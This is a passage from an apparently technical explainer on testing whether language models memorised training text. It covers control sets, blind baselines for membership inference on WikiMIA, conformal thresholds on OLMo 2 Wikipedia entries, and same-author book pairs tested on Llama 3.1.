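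Even so, a hidden false positive is unlikely. Unlike the chatbots, the open models in the 2025 study do not tend to refuse to continue a text, and they completed only boilerplate from the same novel. They are probably weaker at predicting prose than the commercial systems, but the gap would have to be very wide for the commercial systems to produce a false positive. Refusals may also affect the candidates more than the control. Gemini sometimes stopped returning text in the second phase because of a filter against reciting copyrighted material. If such a filter compares the output with known books, it will block passages from *Harry Potter* and let through a novel too new to be on its list. That would lower the candidates' scores and understate the difference between them and the control.

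The case for memorisation in the chatbot study therefore depends much more on the length of the copied blocks than on the control. The longest block from *Harry Potter* was 9,070 words with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 words even with GPT-4.1, and no one has found a model that writes 800 words of an unseen novel by chance. The control matters more for blocks close to the 100-word minimum, and for those, a single book that never reached the second phase is not enough. A better test would put a dozen new novels through both phases, even if a book fails the first. The second phase typically cost less than a dollar per book with Gemini, but often more than a hundred dollars with Claude.

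## WikiMIA: when the control set differs in more than membership

A larger control set does not help if its texts differ from the candidates in some way besides membership that affects the result. A dozen new novels, for example, could all be harder to predict simply because they are newer than the candidates. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from membership inference, where it cast doubt on the results of at least ten new methods.

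Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data, without requiring the model to reproduce it. A researcher computes a score from the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, and calls the text a member if the score passes a threshold. (Researchers call these tests attacks, because an outsider could use one to learn something private.) In principle, these tests can detect traces of training too faint for extraction. Researchers usually measure success by AUC, as in the Hubble results, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

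### A benchmark split by date

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced WikiMIA, a set of test texts. Its members are 394 Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and its non-members are 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards. If a model was trained on Wikipedia and released between those dates, its training data very probably includes the old pages and cannot include the new ones. The same set therefore works for many models whose developers keep their training data secret.

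They also proposed a new test, Min-K%, based on the idea that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words the model finds very surprising. It ignores most of the text and averages the log probabilities of the least probable tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S,

where S is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues set K to 20, so for a 100-token text the score depends on 20 tokens. Across five models, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a test that uses the probability of the whole text. A later variant reached 0.84.

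They then used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. To set a threshold, they compared excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with excerpts from 50 books first published in 2023. Min-K% separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.88. They applied the threshold to 100 books from Books3. In nearly 90 of them, the test classified more than half of the excerpts as training text.

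### Sorting the pages without the model

A page about an event in 2023 contains names and dates that were not in an older model's training data. The model gives such words low probability, and Min-K% scores a page by its least probable words, so a low score could mean that the model did not train on the page or only that the page is about something new.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, separated the two by changing only the non-members. They first ran five membership tests on Pythia models using the Pile's own random division into training and held-out text. They then replaced the held-out Wikipedia pages with pages created from August 2023 onwards. In a further experiment, they went back to the held-out pages but kept only those that shared few seven-word sequences with the training data. These are the AUCs for Pythia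 12B:

| Test | Held-out pages | Later pages | Held-out pages with little overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Comparison with a second model | 0.579 | 0.796 | 0.677 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.644 |
| Comparison with zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.631 |
| Comparison with slightly altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 | 0.612 |

With the random division, the tests performed about as well as guessing. With later pages as the control set, Min-K% scored 0.72, the same as its original average on WikiMIA, although the model had memorised no more than before.

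Two other groups showed that nobody needs a language model to sort WikiMIA. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote a rule that finds the latest date in a text and calls the text a member if that date is before 2023. They also trained a simple classifier on word counts. They compared these "blind" methods with the best published membership test, allowing each to misclassify 5% of the non-members:

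| Method | Consults the model? | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| Best published test | Yes | 43.2% |
| Latest date in the text | No | 52.3% |
| Word counts | No | 94.7% |

In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently got an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA from word counts. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023.

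The GPT-3 result has the same problem. On those older and newer books, Das and colleagues' blind classifier had an AUC of 0.914, higher than the 0.88 from Min-K%. Meeus and colleagues found that fragments such as "didn" and "wasn" helped their classifier, because the formatting of contractions differed between the two groups. GPT-3 may well have trained on Books3, but a threshold that separates old books from new ones would flag many older books even if GPT-3 had not trained on them.

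### How to run the check

Anyone who builds a control set can run a blind baseline on it, and it needs very little computing:

1. Cut the candidates and controls to the length and format in which the model will receive them.
2. Set aside about 20% of each set for testing. Keep all excerpts from one document, and preferably from one author, on the same side of this division.
3. Train a classifier on the remaining 80% to predict, from the text alone, which set an excerpt belongs to. Meeus and colleagues used counts of the words that appeared in at least 5% of the documents.
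4. Measure its AUC on the texts set aside, and repeat with other random divisions. A result clearly above 0.5 means that the sets differ in something besides membership.
5. Look at the words the classifier relied on, correct the cause if possible, and start again.

The second step stops the classifier from succeeding just by recognising a character's name. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's books on one side of the split, their classifier's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, which is still far above chance.

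The fifth step can take several rounds. In one collection of Project Gutenberg books, the researchers limited both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910. Das and colleagues still identified 55% of the members at a 1% false positive rate, partly because the site had changed its link endings from ".htm" to ".html". Using only the text of the books, they identified 17%. Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of each book, where most of the standard notices are, and their classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. The words it used included "mediæval" and racist terms that were less common in the more recently added books.

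A result near 0.5 suggests that the sets match but doesn't prove it, because a better classifier might find a difference that word counts miss. An average can also hide a few unusual texts, so Das and colleagues recommend measuring how many members a blind method can identify with very few false positives. These unusual texts also matter most for extraction.

The classifier can also find differences that hardly affect a language model's predictions. A more direct check is to run both sets through a model that was trained on neither. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for tabular models, and counts only the tested model's accuracy above that of the "blind" model. Phi 4 served a similar purpose for books.

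### Random splits and their overlap

The best remedy is to split one collection at random before training, as the Pile's creators did. Meeus and colleagues found that word counts could barely separate the Pile's training text from its held-out text, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 for seven sources.

However, controls chosen by random division still contain some training text. Duan and colleagues found that about a third of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia pages also occur in the training data, as do 77% of those in held-out GitHub code. Many of these are stock phrases, but some belong to passages that the model trained on.

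Removing the overlapping pages creates a new difference, as the last column of the first table shows. The remaining pages are those least like the training data, while the members still include ordinary pages. After such filtering, the blind classifier of Meeus and colleagues reached 0.86 on GitHub code and 0.78 on medical papers. Duan and colleagues warn against using the filter to build benchmarks. A milder filter, which removed only texts with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences, did little harm except on GitHub.

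Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point out that developers should remove duplicates from the whole collection before dividing it. For existing models, they use the order of training. They took a version of Pythia saved at step 97,000, near the end of its first pass through the data, and treated text seen before that step as members and text seen after it as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups should differ only by chance. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and so did six published membership tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The method requires the training data, its exact order and a saved intermediate model, which few developers release. Wang and colleagues also note that tests that train many comparison models, and so need far more computation, have succeeded on pretraining data.

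Even a random split can fail if it contains too few independent documents. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected posts by one blogger, shuffled them, divided them into three groups and fine-tuned Pythia on the first. They then compared the second group with the third using dataset inference, which combines weak evidence from many texts to judge whether a model trained on a whole collection. The model had trained on neither group, yet the test identified the second as training data in all five versions of the experiment. Each post has its own subject, and the researchers took between 5 and 25 excerpts from each. If a test treats these excerpts as independent, a chance difference in subjects can look like evidence of training.

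### Selecting or writing better controls

When no random split exists, researchers can select matching texts from inside and outside the training data. Meeus and colleagues compared physics, mathematics and computing papers posted on arXiv in the month before a model's cutoff with papers from the month after it. This brought the blind AUC down to 0.53, but the method only works for sources that publish many texts every month, and Meeus and colleagues mention crime novels as a difficult case.

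Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024), in *Nob-MIAs*, instead trained several classifiers on some of the texts, then selected from the rest those that the classifiers were least able to identify as members or non-members. They also tried matching overlap with known training text, but this alone left other differences. Selecting texts with classifiers can only remove differences that those classifiers detect. It also favours texts that could belong to either group, which may not be typical of the books or pages that a researcher wants to judge.

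Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, combined several of these remedies. They filtered the non-members for overlap with OLMo 2's training data, then searched that data for members with similar word frequencies and, where they could measure them, similar dates and quality. The blind AUC was within 0.02 of 0.5 for all nine kinds of text. The two best of 18 membership tests each averaged 0.68, and one of them was the comparison with zlib from the first extraction study in 2020. The better tests averaged 0.88 on a set of school mathematics problems but only 0.50 on scientific papers.

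*OLMo-Detect* also includes a second version that draws members at random without matching them. This changed the AUCs of individual tests by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the simple probability test rose by 0.29, while that of the zlib comparison fell by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide a real difference as well as create a false one, and the direction of the error may depend on the score.

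A third approach is to generate the controls. Zhao and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the texts under test. A word-count classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.76, and a small neural network that also used word order reached 0.99. GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". They had more success when they trained a generator on the suspect texts and then corrected for the remaining differences. For the correction, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the membership scores. If the second does better, the model's predictions contain information about membership that the text does not. They report few false positives, but the method tests a whole collection and gives no threshold for a single passage, so it does not directly solve the problem for extraction.

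### The effect on extraction

An extraction study makes the same comparison, usually without training a classifier, when it uses controls to decide how high a generation probability must be to indicate memorisation. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold so that 1% of the controls pass, and 7% of the candidates pass. She would attribute about 6 percentage points to memorisation. But if the controls are harder to predict than properly matched unseen text, and 4% of that text would have passed, the correct figure is about 3 points. The threshold is too low, and the study reports twice as much memorisation as it should. Controls that are easier to predict than the candidates, or that contain training text, raise the threshold, so the researcher misses some memorised passages.

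Small differences in token probability compound over a 50-token suffix. If the tokens of an unseen candidate are on average 5% more probable than those of a control, the whole suffix is about 11.5 times more probable (1.05⁵⁰). That could push the candidate over a threshold set just above the best control. This is much less likely in the study of open models and books, where the tokens of the best original passage from the new books would have to be at least 38% more probable on average to reach the threshold. The post-cutoff Wikipedia entries used as controls for OLMo 2 are also newer than the candidates, so a threshold set from them needs the blind check.

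Poor results on membership tests do not rule out memorisation. An AUC near 0.5 reflects typical passages, most of which the model has not memorised. The AUC can be this low even when the model reproduces a small number of passages word for word.

Sometimes no close match exists for the control text. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another. A researcher can still compare them with recent mysteries by other writers, but should then describe the baseline as unseen mysteries in general.

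## Wikipedia entries before and after the cutoff: setting a threshold from controls

A researcher with well-matched controls still has to decide how high a candidate must score to count as memorised. The 2025 study of books in open models used a fixed minimum generation probability of 0.1%. In *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues instead calculate the threshold from the controls, which lets the researcher choose the false-positive rate in advance. They call the method a conformal test, after a family of statistical techniques that use only the ranking of scores and assume nothing about how the scores are distributed.

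They tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, with Wikipedia entries from before the training cutoff as candidates and later entries as controls.

### From controls to a threshold

The researcher first fixes everything that could affect a score, including the model, the prompts and the decoding scheme. She also picks α, the false-positive rate she is willing to accept. She has to do this before she sees any scores, because otherwise she could adjust the procedure until the passages she suspects come out on top. The rest takes four steps:

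1. Choose the candidates, such as passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data.
2. Draw N controls by the same rule, except that they must be non-members.
3. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, for example by the generation probability of the suffix.
4. Rank each candidate against the controls and calculate its p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

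The added 1s count the candidate itself, so p is the share of all N + 1 passages that score at least as high as the candidate. The researcher calls the candidate memorised if p is at most α.

She can get the same answer from a single threshold. Let

K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold is the K-th highest control score, and a candidate passes only if it scores strictly higher.

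With 5,000 controls and an α of 0.1%, α(N + 1) is 5.001, so K is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If a candidate scores above the threshold, at most four controls score as high or higher, so its p-value is at most 5/5,001, or 0.09998%. A candidate that ties with the threshold has a p-value of at least 6/5,001, or about 0.12%, and fails.

### Why a rank limits false positives

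If the candidate is a non-member of the same kind as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001 scores. The candidate passes only if its score ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001. Ties can only lower this probability, because they count against the candidate.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that if the candidate is a non-member, swapping it with any of the controls leaves the probabilities of the scores unchanged. It doesn't matter how predictable Wikipedia is or how well the model writes English, since both affect the candidate and the controls alike. *The Secret Sharer* used the same reasoning for planted numbers, which were drawn at random so that every number had the same chance of being chosen. Wikipedia entries were not randomly assigned to exist before 2024, so the guarantee here depends on how closely the controls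 match the candidate.

The test also works when the prompt contains the answer. In the "repeat after me" experiment, the model repeated most of the non-members exactly, so they received the highest possible score, 1. The threshold is therefore also 1 for any reasonable α. No candidate can score higher, so none counts as memorised.

### Short matches

Cooper and colleagues drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and another 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The earlier passages were all in OLMo 2's training data. Every passage had a 50-token prefix, and Cooper and colleagues varied the length of the suffix.

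They began with greedy decoding, under which the model either reproduces a suffix or doesn't. With 10-token suffixes, it reproduced 377 members (7.54%) and 91 controls. Adding 1 to both the count and the total, as in the p-value, gives a false-positive floor of 92/5,001, or 1.84%. That is about a quarter of the member rate, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions would be expected on similar pages the model had never seen. Researchers who tested only members would have attributed all 377 to memorisation.

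The claim in the paper's introduction that 24% of the apparent extractions "are false positives" is slightly too strong. A model can memorise a passage that it could also have generated without memorisation, and the comparison doesn't show which of the 377 passages it would have generated that way.

With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 37 members (0.74%) and a single control, for a floor of 0.04%. Even that control turned out to contain older text, so the true floor is lower still. Results for other lengths show how quickly the floor falls:

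| Suffix length | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 89% |
| 3 tokens | about 32% | about 22% | about 70% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The size of the gap between members and controls is not enough to choose a suffix length. The gap is widest at 3 tokens, at about 10 percentage points, but at that length the model also completes more than a fifth of the pages it has never seen, so an individual match is poor evidence of memorisation.

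### Why longer suffixes support more claims

Greedy decoding allows only one threshold, because every score is 0 or 1. Cooper and colleagues therefore repeated the test with generation probabilities under top-k sampling (k = 40), which let them hold the false-positive rate at the same level for both lengths. To estimate how much memorisation the test detects, they subtract the false-positive rate from the share of members that pass:

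calibrated memorisation rate = share of members above the threshold − K/(N + 1).

These are the results at the 0.1% level:

| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average probability per token at the threshold | 99.5% | 79% |
| Members above the threshold | 1.16% | 2.74% |
| Calibrated memorisation rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced ten times as many 10-token suffixes as 50-token ones. But at the same false-positive rate, the 50-token suffixes revealed about two and a half times as much memorisation.

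This happens because the probability of generating a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives each token of a predictable passage a probability of 80%, and each token of a memorised one 98%. Over 10 tokens, the passages have probabilities of about 11% and 82%, so the memorised one is less than eight times as likely. Over 50 tokens, the probabilities are about 0.0014% and 36%, so the memorised one is about 25,000 times as likely. Unseen pages contain many 10-token stretches that the model can predict almost perfectly, such as the end of a long official name, and these raise the threshold to 0.95. Hardly any unseen page stays that predictable for 50 tokens. About 90% of the 50-token controls had a probability of exactly zero, compared with 41% of the 10-token ones.

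The lower threshold also increases the risk of error. With 10 tokens, even a suffix the model is certain to produce exceeds the threshold by only about 5%, so a slight mismatch between candidates and controls could invalidate the claim. Cooper and colleagues suggest reporting a margin, the number of powers of ten between a candidate's score and the threshold. A 50-token suffix with a probability of 10% has a margin of about 4. If the controls' tokens were on average 5% less probable than they should be, this error would account for a margin of only about 1.

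A suffix can pass the test and still be hard to extract. Someone sampling from the model would need about 335,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a suffix whose probability is at the 50-token threshold.

Accepting more false positives raises the calibrated rate, because fainter traces of training then count. For 50-token suffixes, the rate is about 9% when α is 1% and about 18% when α is 10%. The higher figures are useful for estimating how widespread memorisation is but less useful for identifying memorised passages, because when α is 10%, about 28% of the members pass, and 10% would be expected to pass without any memorisation.

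### Twelve contaminated controls

At the strictest level possible with 5,000 controls, K is 1 and the threshold is the highest control score. A single passage of training text among the controls can then determine the result.

Twelve of the controls (0.24%) contained text from before the cutoff, even though their entries were dated 2024. Two were the highest-scoring controls, and Cooper and colleagues found the other ten in an exhaustive manual check with the help of AI agents. Ten of the twelve had scores near the top, while the remaining two scored zero and made no difference. Removing all twelve raised the calibrated rate at the strictest level from 0.44% to 3.06%, which increased the number of passages above the threshold from about 23 to about 154.

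The main results above, including the 2.64% figure, come from the full set of controls. Cooper and colleagues kept the contaminated controls to show that they make the test more conservative.

Cleaning the controls can instead set the threshold too low. Researchers will look hardest at the controls with the highest scores, because those determine the threshold. If they too readily assume that these passages come from older sources, they will discard true non-members. They should therefore remove a control only when they can identify the earlier text, however high its score. Cleaning makes no sense for very short suffixes, since nearly every sequence of one or two tokens appears in older text.

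The experiment also checks the fixed 0.1% threshold from the study of books. Only two of the 5,000 controls had a generation probability above 0.1%, and both were contaminated. For Wikipedia passages and this model, that threshold was safe but much stricter than necessary. Even with the contaminated controls included, the fifth-highest control score was more than a hundred times lower than the threshold.

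### Larger models

The Enron study left open whether larger models complete more training text because they memorise more or because they predict all text better. The conformal test helps separate these explanations because each model gets its own threshold. If a larger model is better at predicting unseen pages, its control scores rise, which raises its threshold.

Cooper and colleagues ran the same candidates and the cleaned set of controls through three sizes of OLMo 2. This time they sampled from the model's whole vocabulary, so that no suffix had a probability of exactly zero. These are the calibrated rates for 50-token suffixes:

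| Target false-positive rate | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

Both larger models memorised more than the smallest one at every level. They were indistinguishable from each other at the strictest level but clearly different at the others. This may be because the extra capacity mostly increases the number of passages that are weakly memorised and adds few that are memorised almost completely, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

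### Limits of the guarantee

The promised false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls that a researcher might have drawn. Each set gives a slightly different threshold, and some thresholds are too low. With N = 5,000 and K = 5, the actual false-positive rate lies between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible sets, and it exceeds the promised level for 44% of them. For the set she actually drew, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the rate is at most 0.18%. Using this bound would lower the calibrated rate for the Wikipedia results by only 0.08 percentage points.

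The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With N controls, a p-value of this kind cannot fall below 1/(N + 1), as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The minimum is 0.02% with 5,000 controls and about 1% with 100. The study of commercial chatbots used a single new novel as its control, so the smallest possible p-value for any of its books would be one half. A dozen new novels would lower the minimum to 1/13, or about 8%.

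The guarantee also applies to one candidate at a time. A researcher who tests 5,000 non-member passages at the 0.1% level should expect about five false positives. This was not a concern for OLMo 2, because every candidate was a known member, but it matters to someone who wants a list of the works that a secretive developer used. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 0.1% over 5,000 candidates would require about five million controls.

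A more practical aim is to limit the share of false positives on the list, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values of her J candidates from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rδ/J, and lists the first r candidates. The expected share of false positives is then at most δ. With 5,000 candidates, 5,000 controls and δ = 5%, she can list passages only if at least 20 qualify together, because the smallest possible p-value is about 0.02% and the threshold rδ/J does not reach that level until r = 20.

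The p-values are not independent because they all come from the same controls, so an unlucky draw of controls would affect every candidate at once. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure is still valid if the non-members are independent and the scores have no ties. Top-k sampling produces many tied scores of zero, so a researcher would have to sample from the whole vocabulary or break the ties at random.

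Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, make the procedure less cautious by estimating what share of the candidates are members. If the estimate is 40%, they multiply every p-value by 0.6. On WikiMIA, with a target of 5% false positives among the selected texts, their method's rate for one Pythia model was 4.9%, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method. However, all the non-members in WikiMIA are recent pages, so recent controls match them. If the candidates included old pages that the developer had left out of the training data, recent controls might set the threshold too low, and the 5% guarantee would no longer hold.

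The OLMo 2 experiment also splits pages by date, but its date ranges are adjacent, so they match much more closely than those in WikiMIA. Cooper and colleagues describe matching as a best effort. If the 2024 entries are still the harder ones to predict, the true false-positive rate is above 0.1%.

The test puts no limit on missed memorisation, so the calibrated rate is best read as a minimum.

Choosing candidates close to the cutoff makes them a better match for the controls, but the 2.64% then applies only to Wikipedia entries from 2021 to 2023. The rate for older entries could well be higher. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that models are most likely to memorise text that has been on the web for years, because other sites have had time to copy it.

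### Comparing texts or comparing models

While the conformal test compares different texts on the same model, the strongest membership tests generally compare different models on the same text, as in counterfactual memorisation. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known of these, the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The researcher trains many reference models on random samples of data, some with the text and some without it. She records how well each model predicts the text and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. She then checks under which curve the score of the model being tested is more likely.

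Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge membership tests by how many members they identify at false-positive rates of 0.1% or below, since a test can do well on average without identifying any member with confidence. By that standard, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks. Cooper and colleagues took their title and their preference for low false-positive rates from this work.

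With 256 reference models, ranking alone cannot support a false-positive rate below about 0.4%, so LiRA relies on a fitted bell curve to go lower. The result is then only as reliable as the assumption that the scores follow such a curve. The conformal test does not need this assumption, but it needs more controls to reach a lower rate. Scoring another 5,000 control passages takes very little computing compared with training a language model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the "gold standard" for high-precision tests, but notes that the need for hundreds of extra models limits its use.

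LiRA estimates how a text would have scored if the model had not trained on it, whereas the conformal test estimates how often similar unseen texts score as high. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how the results can differ. In it, half of all models trained without a certain text would still predict it well because of chance events in training, but none of them would predict the control texts well. A comparison with the controls would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, even though it would wrongly flag this text half of the time.

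This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which covers a candidate drawn at random from the same population as the controls, since such a draw would rarely produce an unusual text of this kind. The guarantee suits a survey of 5,000 random Wikipedia passages better than a lawsuit over one article chosen because a chatbot could recite it. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues accept the extraction of long passages as sound evidence, assuming that a model would almost never produce them without having trained on them.

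Reference models do not remove the need for matched text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. Their reference model came from the developers' own released run of the same stage, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. This reference model was almost ideal, and better than any outsider could expect to have.

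For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, comparison with this reference gave an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. One reason was that a single threshold was used for several kinds of text. Setting a separate threshold for each source, based on unseen documents of the same kind, raised the share identified to 16.5%. The share was 52% for posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% for full scientific papers.

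When a paper was inserted once, the average probability of its tokens rose by about 2.3% compared with its partner. But the papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out also became about 4.3% more probable than under the reference model, probably because most of the inserted text was other scientific papers. The unseen documents were necessary because comparing only the two models would have shown a clear increase for papers that neither had trained on.

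## Pairs of books by the same author: controls that quote the training data

The Wikipedia experiment estimates what share of a large collection of pages a model has memorised. An author suing over one novel wants to know how much of that novel the model has memorised, and an average over other texts doesn't measure that. In *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues therefore also score every passage of a book from the training data and compare the scores with those of a newer book by the same author.

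They call this a census because it tests the whole book instead of a sample. The result is exact for that book, model and procedure, so it needs no confidence interval. However, it has no guaranteed false-positive rate. The conformal test's guarantee requires that an unseen candidate could swap places with any of the controls, but the 60,000 passages that a sliding window may cut from one new novel do not behave like separate draws. Neighbouring passages share most of their text, and even passages that don't overlap may belong to the same conversation.

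### The four pairs

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on four pairs of books:

| Author | Book in the training data | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown | *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) | *The Secret of Secrets* (2025) |
| Suzanne Collins | *The Hunger Games* (2008) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025) |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates | *We Were Eight Years in Power* (2017) | *The Message* (2024) |
| Joseph Finder | *Killer Instinct* (2006) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* (2025) |

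The older books are all in Books3, and the controls all came out after the model's cutoff in December 2023.

The two books in each pair share a genre and the author's style. Brown's two novels also belong to the same series, as do Collins's, so the books in each of these pairs share characters and parts of the plot. A model trained on *The Hunger Games* has learned the names and customs of its invented country, which should also help it predict *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The control's scores therefore include the benefit of knowing the author and the setting.

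### Coverage and the threshold

Coverage is again the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix with a generation probability above a threshold τ. A given character lies in about 20 overlapping suffixes.

The 2025 study of books used a fixed τ of 0.1%. Here, each pair gets its own, which is the highest score in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten:

τ = 10^⌈log₁₀(highest control score)⌉,

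where the brackets mean rounding up. If the highest control score is 3 × 10⁻²², the threshold is 10⁻²¹. The rounding makes the test slightly stricter and avoids relying on the leading digits, which are unreliable for numbers this small.

The false-positive rate can be above zero even though no passage in the control can score above this threshold. Suppose the model had trained on neither book, and the two were equally long and equally predictable. Each would then be equally likely to contain the highest-scoring passage, so the older book would have nearly an even chance of containing at least one passage above the threshold. The evidence of memorisation is therefore weak if only a few suffixes pass and strong if half the book does.

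### Removing quotations from the control

The threshold depends on a single passage, so one famous quotation can distort it. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which any large collection of web text is bound to contain many times. It also quotes *The Hunger Games*, the book under test. If these passages had stayed in the control, they could have raised the threshold close to 1, and hardly any of *The Hunger Games* would have counted as memorised.

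In the main Wikipedia results, the researchers could afford to leave twelve contaminated controls in place, because the threshold was the fifth-highest score among 5,000. For the books, they had to find the contaminated passages and take them out:

1. They looked up the text behind the highest scores in the control book.
2. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, search the web for an earlier source of each passage. It worked through the passages one at a time instead of judging a whole list at once.
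3. A person checked every passage that Claude had identified.
4. They removed only the passages with a verified earlier source, and set the threshold from the highest-scoring passage of the author's own prose.

They did not clean the older books, because the aim was to measure how much of the whole book the model had memorised, including its quotations. Coverage measures how much of a book's text the model has memorised from any source, and cannot show that the model learned it from the copy in Books3. This matters especially for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, because Coates first published its main essays in *The Atlantic*, and Phi 4 could complete some of the book's quotations without having trained on the book. A researcher who cared about the author's own prose could report a second figure that leaves out the quotations.

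### Results

These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Book | Threshold | Average probability per token at the threshold | Coverage | Coverage with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 38% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 29% | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 33% | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | 33% | almost none | almost none |

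The thresholds are very small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. Even the most predictable original passage in *The Secret of Secrets* has an average probability of at most 38% per token. The corresponding figure for OLMo 2 on unseen Wikipedia entries was 79%, so these books contain nothing nearly as formulaic as some encyclopedia passages.

In *Killer Instinct*, only one suffix passed, about what we would expect from a book the model had never seen. The model did train on *Killer Instinct*, but the scores for the whole book are indistinguishable from those for *The Oligarch's Daughter*.

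The controls in all four pairs are between 7 and 22 years newer than the books they are compared with. This is a weakness, because WikiMIA showed how misleading a difference in dates can be. If novels from 2025 were harder for Llama to predict, *Killer Instinct* should have scored higher than *The Oligarch's Daughter* even without memorisation, but it did not. This makes a large effect of age less likely, though one pair of thrillers can't settle the question for the other authors.

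Cooper and colleagues also ran the four pairs through the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its thresholds were lower for every pair and ranged from 10⁻³⁶ to 10⁻²². For *The Message*, the two models' thresholds differed by a factor of a trillion. The larger model is much better at predicting prose it has never seen, so the researchers would have mistaken some of that skill for memorisation if they had used the smaller model's threshold for both.

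### How much depends on the threshold

The researchers decided which control passages to remove after they had seen the scores. As with the Wikipedia controls, removing original text by mistake would set the threshold too low, so they required a verified source for each removal. Some cases still call for judgement. For example, a suffix might begin with a ten-word catchphrase from an earlier novel and continue with new dialogue. Under the definition in *First Principles*, it is a member only if the training data contains a near-copy of the whole suffix, so it should stay in the control. But someone who finds the catchphrase on a fan site might remove the whole suffix anyway. A stricter procedure would hide the scores from the people who judge the sources, and include some low-scoring passages so that they could not assume every passage had scored highly.

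A short control also tends to give a lower threshold, because the highest score in a book can only rise as the book gets longer. If a candidate the model had never seen were three times as long as an otherwise similar control, it would have roughly a 75% chance of containing the highest-scoring passage of the two books. *The Secret of Secrets* is by far the longest of the four controls and gave the highest threshold. But length is not the only influence, since *The Message* is the shortest and its threshold was still a thousand times higher than that of *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

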